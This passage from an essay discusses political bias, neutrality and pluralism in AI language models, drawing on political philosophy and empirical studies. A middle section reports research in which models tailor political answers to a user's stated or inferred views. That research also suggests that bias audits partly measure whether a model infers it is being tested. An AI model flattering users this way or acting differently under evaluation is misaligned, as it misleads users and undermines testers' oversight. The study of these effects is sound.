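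The fourth step is the hardest to defend, because people also disagree about what it means to treat claims fairly. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, drawing on the philosopher John Broome, argues that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Someone who lives in Crimea presumably has a stronger claim over what a model says about the peninsula than someone in Chile. But a Ukrainian who fled Crimea in 2014 and a Russian who has since moved there would disagree about whose claim is stronger, and the process would have to settle that disagreement before it could begin.

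Bashir, a writer on AI, points out that Gabriel's work on fair procedures largely leaves open who controls them. At present, developers do. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) suggests that people should also actively endorse the resulting principles. That would protect them from a process that is fair only in theory. But whether a model is acceptable would then depend partly on whether people accept it, so a group could remove its own reason to accept the model by refusing to endorse the principles.

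Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask why the public should decide the rules for a model instead of moral experts. If we knew the right rules, we could justify them by showing that they were right. Since we don't, supporters of democracy hope to justify the rules by giving everyone affected a say.

The usual training methods do not give groups good reason to accept answers they dislike. Schuster and Kilov argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) that neither human ratings nor written principles provide enough evidence or political legitimacy for a model's controversial answers. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these methods were never meant to do so. In their view, the methods put values into a model, and either the public or a panel of experts could choose those values.

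According to Steingrüber and Baum, the most promising argument for letting the public choose is about coercion. It depends on four claims:

1. The people who set a model's rules can coerce its users through the model.
2. Such coercion would be wrong unless something justified it.
3. A democratic procedure can justify it.
4. Leaving the rules to experts cannot solve the problem.

Disputes about bias probably do not involve any coercion that needs justifying. Steingrüber and Baum imagine a shopping assistant that refuses on moral grounds to buy meat. If people have no other practical way to shop, the refusal restricts their freedom. If they can easily use another assistant or walk to a shop, it coerces them no more than a vegan supermarket does. A slanted answer restricts people even less, since they can read it and disagree. The real complaint is that a slanted default influences people who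 never asked for a slant. That influence may need justifying too, but supporters of democracy would have to explain when influence becomes wrong, which is harder than explaining what is wrong with coercion.

It is also unclear whether democracy could provide the justification. Any vote needs rules, such as giving everyone an equal vote, and some people reject those rules. A second vote to settle them would need rules of its own. What everybody can agree on may be too little to guide a model, and anything added to it is imposed on somebody. Supporters of voting can answer that a procedure can be justified even if some people dispute it. A group that rejects equal votes has to propose an alternative, and other groups are even less likely to accept one that gives that group extra votes.

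### Equal treatment with unequal effects

Some groups will say they don't care what the developer intended. Suppose a religious community teaches its children to defer to their elders, and a chatbot whose developer aimed to be neutral describes all traditions evenly. Some of the community's teenagers begin to compare traditions and then leave, while secular families lose nothing similar.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) makes a similar argument about party politics. It cites research in which training models to be more truthful made them lean further left, probably because liberals are closer to the scientific consensus on issues such as climate. A conservative could agree that honesty is a decent aim and still notice that pursuing it benefits the left.

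Like Rawls, most defenders of neutrality do not require equal effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* cites an argument by the philosopher Steven Wall that they reject this standard too quickly. But nobody can say how many followers each religion would have if chatbots had no effect, so there is no baseline for equalising effects. A model designed to equalise its effects would also have to produce more persuasive arguments for whatever its readers found least convincing.

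Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* defends a middle position, neutrality of treatment. A policy is neutral in this sense if it accommodates rival ways of life equally, whatever its intent and however well each way of life then does. By this standard, the religious community cannot complain that the chatbot describes every tradition evenly, but it could complain if the chatbot described other traditions in their followers' words and this community's tradition in the words of its critics.

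Equal treatment is a weaker defence when a group is disadvantaged by past injustice. Xiang (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, describes two views of American discrimination law. The first, which the Supreme Court increasingly favours, is that the law should stop people from being treated differently because of traits such as race. The second is that it should actively dismantle the structures that past discrimination left behind. Xiang points out that even perfectly representative data would only make AI an accurate mirror of an unjust society. So a people whose language was long banned from schools and newspapers has a stronger complaint about its small share of the training text than a movement that has simply lost supporters.

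### Groups that reject neutrality

Perfectionists believe that some ways of life are objectively better than others, and many of them think governments should promote the better ones. The philosopher Huang Yong (2023), in an essay whose Chinese title means *Liberal Neutrality, State Perfectionism and Confucianism*, treats Confucianism as a view of this kind, though he thinks perfectionism has serious problems. To perfectionists, a model that refuses to rank ways of life is biased towards a view they think is wrong.

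Religious versions of the objection can be even stronger. If salvation depends on believing the right things, a model that lists the true faith as one option among several could do its users terrible harm. Rawls declines to argue with people who insist on the whole truth in politics. The philosopher Samuel Freeman says that a government that enforces a religion's aims violates people's freedom and equality, but this will not persuade a believer who puts salvation above both.

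A more promising argument starts from what the believer already accepts. Every religion is a minority worldwide, so a global model that preached would probably preach somebody else's doctrine. Many traditions also teach that faith is worthless if it comes from pressure or manipulation. A believer can therefore prefer a model that doesn't preach without valuing neutrality for its own sake. Philosophers who accept this kind of agreement, in which people support a rule for different reasons, call it convergence. Such agreement is fragile when it rests only on the balance of power, because a group that gained control of the most popular model would lose its reason for restraint.

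### Who counts as reasonable?

Public reason requires agreement only from reasonable people. For Rawls, reasonable people offer others fair terms, keep to those terms if others do, and accept that sincere people will go on disagreeing about religion and morality. Critics suspect that this requirement is circular, because if anyone who rejects the terms is unreasonable, then all reasonable people accept them by definition.

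Joseph Raz turned this suspicion into a dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. If rules must be acceptable to people roughly as they are, racists can veto a rule against discrimination. If rules must be acceptable only to idealised people, it is unclear how they are justified to the real people who live under them. Other critics argue that public reason is self-defeating, because many people cannot accept its principle that rules must be acceptable to everyone.

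People of any faith can pass or fail a test of reciprocity, so the charge of winning by definition is unfair. It would be fair if "reasonable" meant "agrees with liberals". A group fails the test if it wants a model to state its doctrine as fact to everyone but would object if a rival's doctrine got the same treatment. A very strict religious group passes if it asks the model to describe every faith as its followers would. The test still excludes some groups because of the terms they offer others, so a developer that relies on it can't say that everyone has reason to accept its model.

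The philosopher Gerald Gaus would exclude fewer groups, because he asks what real people would accept after a "respectable amount" of good reasoning from their own commitments. But with more groups included, they may agree on fewer rules. *Beyond Preferences* took two of its standards for a good constitution, fairness and consensus, partly from public reason. But it hardly idealised its participants, so its survey shows what they accepted, not what they had good reason to accept.

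### Votes that outsiders never joined

For Rawls, a majority can bind a minority because both are citizens of the same state, which most people enter by birth and leave only by death, and because they exercise its power together. A chatbot's users have no such relationship. Nobody elected the Americans who voted on principles for Anthropic's experimental model, and a Nigerian user would have no duty to defer to their conclusions. Including Nigerians in the vote might not be enough either, just as a vote among your neighbours on what colour to paint your house would not bind you merely because they let you take part.

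However, users are free to ignore a chatbot's answers, so accepting a model doesn't require a duty to obey it. Their reason to accept a model depends on whether they have a fair complaint about a default that somebody had to choose. People whose views had a real chance of influencing the choice have a weaker complaint than people the organisers never asked. OpenAI's English-only consultation therefore gives a person it excluded very little reason to accept the result.

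### What if some moral claims are true?

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is correct, and one of those truths is that slavery is wrong, then a model that presents two sides on slavery creates a false balance, just as it would on a settled question of science. An unbiased model would follow the evidence, and a group that defended slavery would have good reason to accept the model's answer even if none of its members recognized that reason.

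But realism doesn't specify which moral claims are true. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* discusses an argument that we should distrust even widely shared values as a guide for AI, because evolution may have shaped them for reasons unrelated to their truth.

If there is a moral truth, a vote might help to find it. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows, provided that they judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If three voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time, and adding voters lowers that further. Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters almost never meet the theorem's conditions, and that experts could use it to defend a vote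 among themselves. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, and supporters of democracy say we don't know whether there is one.

Moral relativism is the view that moral claims are true only relative to a culture or some other standpoint. On this view, "Adult children must obey their parents" might be true by one culture's standards and false by another's. A model can't assert or deny the claim without adopting some culture's standpoint, and none of them is neutral. The model can still describe each culture's standards, and its description can be right or wrong.

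Relativism doesn't support tolerance, though people often think it does. If a culture's standards require everyone to spread the true faith, an even-handed model violates those standards. Under relativism, the duty to be balanced would hold only for cultures that believe in it.

Nobody has settled whether moral realism or relativism is correct, but that doesn't make it the safe choice for a model to treat the two sides of every moral question alike. Robinson argues in *Moral Disagreement and Artificial Intelligence* that disagreement about metaethics can support either looking for the truth or looking for a fair compromise. People can also be unsure about metaethics and still be far more confident about some moral claims than about others.

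The philosophers MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, which is to weight each moral view by how likely it is to be correct and choose the option with the highest expected value. Suppose a direct answer to a moral question is worth 10 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, while a balanced answer is worth 7 either way. Under this rule, the direct answer is better whenever the developer is more than 70% confident in it. A developer who is 50% confident that assisted dying is permissible should choose the balanced answer, because saying directly that it is permissible has an expected value of only 0.5 × 10 = 5. A developer who is 95% confident that it is wrong to marry off a 12-year-old should have the model say so, because that has an expected value of 9.5.

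The stakes also matter. If a balanced answer about child marriage might encourage a parent to go ahead, it could be worth only 3, and the direct answer would be better at any confidence above 30%. Balance can be the right response to uncertainty, depending on how likely each view is and how much harm a mistake would do.

Somebody still has to choose the numbers that go into this calculation. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* argues that combining people's views cannot bypass deep moral commitments, and the same seems true here. A community that practises child marriage would enter a different probability from the developer's and get a different answer. A developer can use the calculation to decide what to do given its own beliefs, but the result gives that community no new reason to share those beliefs.

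## Would several systems, or one that adapts to its user, be accepted more widely?

A model does not have to give everyone the same fixed answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to serve people who disagree. In Overton pluralism, the model presents the range of reasonable views. In steerable pluralism, it takes whichever view the user asks for. In distributional pluralism, it gives each view as often as that view occurs in a given population.

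Suppose 70% of a country's people want to legalise assisted dying and 30% don't. An Overton-pluralistic model gives every user the arguments on both sides. A steerable model gives a Catholic or a libertarian answer, depending on which the user requests. A distributional model supports legalisation in about 70% of conversations and opposes it in the rest.

### A range of views in every answer

The Overton window is the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. This approach is close to balance, but the model may have to present five or six views instead of two.

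Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how many views models' answers include. For three of 60 questions, each of 1,208 Americans wrote their own opinion, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on opinions other participants had written. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as holding one view. An answer counted as including a view if the group holding that view rated the answer at least 4 on average.

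A model's score on a question is the number of views its answer includes, divided by the number of views people hold. For example, participants held six views on gun control, so an answer that represented only the 61% who wanted stricter laws and the 5% with a mixed position would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each view by its number of supporters and would give that answer about 0.66. Small groups would prefer developers to use the first version and large groups the second, just as they would disagree about aggregation rules.

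The eight models, all now old, had average scores between 0.35 and 0.41, so a typical answer left out about 60% of the views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared these scores with the perceived-slant scores from Westwood's study. Models that included more views tended to look more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between the number of views and apparent neutrality. Only seven models appeared in both studies, so this could easily be chance. The pattern is plausible, though, because a vague centrist answer can look neutral while representing hardly anyone's views.

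Including more views may not win more approval. Stray and colleagues point out that by this definition, adding a view always improves an answer, but real readers may like the answer less because it now includes their opponents' views or is too long. People may also not feel represented by an answer that mentions their view once among many. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which trains models to give wider answers, changed the benchmark's automated judge for a similar reason, since the original judge estimates whether a user would feel that the entire response represents their view.

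A model could also raise its score by listing every position it can generate. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends a second measure, validity, which is the share of the views in an answer that people support or regard as defensible. If an answer lists five views on gun control and two of them match the six that people hold, its validity is 2/5.

Some groups could still object to this kind of model. Poole-Dayan and colleagues drew their list of views from English-speaking Americans, so it might omit an opinion that is common in India but rare in the United States. A developer that used a worldwide list would have to decide how many supporters a view needs to count as reasonable, and groups whose views had too few would complain. Groups that think a question has only one defensible answer would also complain.

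### A viewpoint on request

A steerable model avoids some of these complaints because users choose which viewpoint it takes. Sorensen and colleagues argue that a model fixed on its makers' values is of little use to people who don't share them. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) tested models on questions without a consensus answer and found that they could argue effectively for opposing sides. But when the same models acted as judges, they often took a side, for example by promoting vegetarianism on health and environmental grounds. The ability to argue for any view therefore does not make a model neutral by default, and people who never ask for a viewpoint get the default.

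Somebody also has to decide which viewpoints users may request. Most people would exclude hate speech, but groups disagree about what counts as hateful. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering can stereotype people. A user who requests "the Muslim view" of a question gets a single answer that many Muslims disagree with. Some groups will also object to the answers other people can get, even if they never see those answers themselves.

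### Answers in proportion to a population

Distributional pluralism applies the standard of representation to the whole spread of a population's answers. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it mainly for simulating populations, such as to test a survey before sending it to real people. They compared several models' answers with survey answers from Japan, the United States and Germany, using a distance measure where 0 means identical. Post-training moved every model further from all three publics. For Google's Gemma, the distance from Japanese opinion rose from 0.33 to 0.51. These models are old, but *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) reports a similar narrowing of responses in open-ended writing.

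Even a perfectly proportional model would be hard for its users to accept, because a person who asks once hears only one side, and minorities would rarely hear their own view. Sorensen and colleagues also ask which population a general product like ChatGPT should represent.

### When the model guesses who is asking

A model may infer which viewpoint a user wants even if the user doesn't request one. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models American survey questions and checked whether each answer was closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. They then repeated the 500 most divisive questions with an opening sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." For 30 of the questions, they also asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear.

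| What the user said | Answers closer to Democrats' (range across models) | Model thought the user wanted the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about themselves | 70–77% | 75% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% | 87% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% | 19% |

By the researchers' main measure, the models' answers shifted eight times as far for the Republican as for the Democrat. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models had already inferred a user who wanted Democratic answers, so the word "Democrat" added little information. When the researchers asked the models to describe the person behind the plain questions, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, a pollster or an academic. If they are right, a test of political bias partly measures the model's inference about who is testing it.

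That guess probably does not explain most of the leftward lean. When the user claimed to be an ordinary American, or a retiree who had received a survey in the mail, the answers moved less than a tenth as far to the right as they did for the conservative Republican. So either the models treat nearly every user as wanting left-leaning answers, or they lean left for other reasons. The Republican's sentence may also have worked partly as an instruction to answer like a Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this almost certainly contributed to the larger shift, but argue that it cannot fully explain it.

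A model can also infer a user's politics from earlier conversations. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT accounts opinions on diversity programmes, abortion, guns and vaccination, without naming a party. They did this through memory and custom instructions, which carry information between chats. They then asked eight questions about other subjects in new chats, without requesting political answers. Answers to accounts with Republican-sounding opinions mentioned the economy and local matters more often, while answers to those with Democratic-sounding opinions mentioned democracy and global matters more. The study used only three accounts and an old model, GPT-4o.

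Adaptation can also narrow the range of views people hear. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) found that models include fewer views once a user reveals a belief. Suppose two neighbours disagree about immigration, and each asks a chatbot whether it lowers wages. The chatbot tells one about studies that found losses for low-paid workers, and the other about studies that found none. Both answers may be accurate, and both neighbours may call the chatbot unbiased, as users of flattering chatbots did. But they have incompatible accounts of the evidence, and each believes that a neutral source supports them.

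Other kinds of adaptation are harmless. A model can use examples from the user's country, or explain what the user's own religion teaches, without changing its account of the facts. OpenAI lets its models infer a user's preferences about style, but says that truthfulness and objectivity "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". Under this rule, users who want a slanted answer have to ask for it, so they know it is slanted. GPT-5 does not seem to have followed this rule in Törnberg and Schimmel's test. Its answers shifted about as much as any model's, although the user had only stated an identity and asked for the model's view.

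### Many assistants, like many newspapers

LeCun argues instead for a wide choice of assistants, for the same reason that democracies want a wide choice of newspapers. He kept making this case after leaving Meta. G20 Interfaith's *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1* reports that he predicted assistants on phones and smart glasses will soon supply nearly all the information people consume. At the VivaTech conference in Paris, he called for a free, open model on which anyone could build an assistant for their own language, culture and values, according to Maddyness. An American decision had recently suspended foreign users' access to some of Anthropic's tools, which gave governments another reason to want an alternative.

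Poole-Dayan and colleagues' data support part of LeCun's argument. A person who read all eight models' answers would have found about 69% of the views, compared with about 39% from one model. But few people will put the same question to eight chatbots. Newspaper readers often know a paper's politics and can see rival headlines on the same news-stand, whereas an assistant answers in private. People may also choose an assistant because it agrees with them, which would leave them with the same problem as the two neighbours.

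Models from different makers express different views. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the United Nations' six official languages each model supported. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked how positive the writer seemed about the person. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Chinese models answering in Chinese were generally more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

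Models from the same country differed too. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with progressive causes such as equality, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's was more favourable to figures associated with disadvantaged groups and Baidu's to those associated with central planning. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers did not try to explain the differences.

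Post-training may be part of the reason. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven small models before and after post-training. Each model had to say which of two countries had acted more justifiably in an invented incident, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft. Before post-training, six of the seven were close to neutral about China. Afterwards, all three Western models had moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models had moved towards it. Alibaba's Qwen changed most and ended up favouring China by odds of about 18 to 1.

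None of the other Chinese models ended up clearly favouring China, and seven models are too few to establish a general rule. The earlier versions may also have had leanings that the test did not detect, so the result does not rule out the training text as a cause. Still, it suggests that a community that controls post-training can change a model's political answers without replacing all its training text.

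### National models and the minorities inside them

Several countries already have their own models. Teuken's German developers designed it to reflect European values better than English-centred models do. In Buyl and colleagues' study, Teuken and Gemini were both among the most progressive models, while Jais, from the United Arab Emirates, was near the conservative and nationalist end. A conservative German therefore has no more reason to be satisfied with Teuken than with Gemini, and a liberal in the Emirates might prefer either of them to Jais.

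Separate models can still reduce the number of dissatisfied people. Suppose two countries of equal size disagree about a default, with 70% in favour in one and 70% against in the other. A single default would match the views of half the users, whichever option the developer chose. Separate national defaults would match the views of 70%. The other 30% in each country would get a default they oppose, and they would no longer share a model with the foreign majority that agrees with them.

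*Living constitutions*, by researchers at the University of Southern Denmark, proposes a way to keep such minorities from disappearing. In its example, the first draft of a Danish model's rules could draw on Danish and European law, and on a survey in which 300,000 Danes ranked the welfare society, freedom and trust as their top values. Citizens could then propose new rules or challenge old ones. A committee of developers and randomly chosen citizens would mark each rule as settled, contested or underdetermined.

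A rule is contested if the disagreement survives informed discussion, comes from a group rather than scattered individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. The constitution then includes both the majority's and the minority's versions, with equal standing. A rule is underdetermined if the right behaviour depends on where people use the model, for example because two countries' laws conflict.

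The proposal leaves open how the model should act on a contested rule. The model could present both versions, use the majority's version unless the setting calls for the minority's, or refer the decision to a human. Members of the minority would probably prefer that it present both versions rather than default to the majority's. The proposal treats commitments based on human rights as settled from the start, so a group that disputes one would find it harder to have its version recorded.

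The researchers simulated the process with 1,000 citizens and a 50-seat committee, with developers holding half the seats. When at most 55% of the citizens were trying to insert harmful rules, at least 90% of the adopted rules were harmless in at least 95% of runs. Giving developers three quarters of the seats protected the constitution almost completely, but left citizens with less power. These results depend on developers always acting in good faith and on every rule being either harmful or harmless, but the groups often disagree about which rules are harmful.

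A government that controls the press could write the rules itself, without the committee. Its model would be sovereign in that no foreign company controlled it, but citizens would depend on the state for their answers. Democratic governments are tempted to define bias too. Rationale Magazine's *It's fantasy to think AI can be free from bias and ideology* argues that the American order on "woke AI" contradicts itself by demanding unbiased models while dictating how they should discuss diversity programmes. Buyl and colleagues warn that rules enforcing neutrality invite political abuse because neutrality is poorly defined. They would prefer governments to require openness about model design, prevent monopolies and encourage local alternatives.

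Many groups could not build their own model. geopolitique.eu's *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026) argues that only the United States and China can hope to control everything AI depends on, and that other countries should share open components. A people spread across several countries, such as the Kurds, may have no government that would build a model for them.

### The case for a shared source

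The main objection to having many systems is that people who disagree still live under the same laws, and they need some agreed facts to vote, bargain and judge whether a policy has worked. A widely shared model also makes its mistakes in public, where the people they offend can find them and complain, whereas a partisan assistant's slanted answers mostly reach people who are inclined to like them. Americans on opposite sides often approve of the same balanced answer, so a developer may be able to please both with one system.

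But an error in a shared source can mislead everybody at once, and whoever controls the source has a great deal of power. Buyl and colleagues add that a dominant model could gradually shift the political centre of what people write with it. Sorensen and colleagues cite research finding that unfairness increases when many decision-makers use the same system. If every employer screens applicants with one model, a person it wrongly rejects has nowhere else to apply.

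The case for sharing one system is strongest on questions of fact, such as how many people died in a war. It is weaker on questions of value, where nobody can show that one answer is right for everyone, and weaker still if one company controls the system.

### Common limits, adjustable defaults and competing providers

In a mixed design, all models would follow a few common limits, such as not inventing evidence and not helping to build weapons. By default, they would present the range of reasonable views, but users could explicitly ask for something else. People who distrusted a particular company or government could use a competing provider's model.

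OpenAI already combines hard rules with adjustable defaults, but only in its own products. Project Tapestry aims to have countries and institutions train one open model together, using their own data and hardware. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, runs the project, and LeCun is its chief science adviser. Participants would exchange only the model's internal numbers, not their data, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. Each could then build its own assistants on the shared model, at a much lower cost than starting from scratch.

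This design would probably satisfy more people than a single fixed default. Users who dislike the default could change it, and minorities could use an assistant from another country or community unless their government blocked it. It would not satisfy people who object to what other people's assistants will do. For example, a believer who thinks that no chatbot should write jokes about a prophet would still object if the neighbours' assistant wrote them.

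Someone would also have to set the common limits. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec and the public can comment, but staff from several departments approve the final text. A government could set limits for its own country, but might define them to favor its own side. An international agreement on human rights would have wider support, though it would give little guidance on most disputed answers.

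Whoever wrote the limits might struggle to enforce them. People with enough skill and computing power can retrain an open model to ignore its limits, so a shared open model would depend on the good faith of everyone who adapted it. A company can protect a closed model better, but then users have to trust the company.

A short list of limits would be the easiest to agree on. Nearly everyone would accept a ban on instructions for making bombs, but that would not reduce bias. A ban on false statements would do more to reduce it, but groups that accepted the ban would still disagree about which statements on Jerusalem or Taiwan are false.
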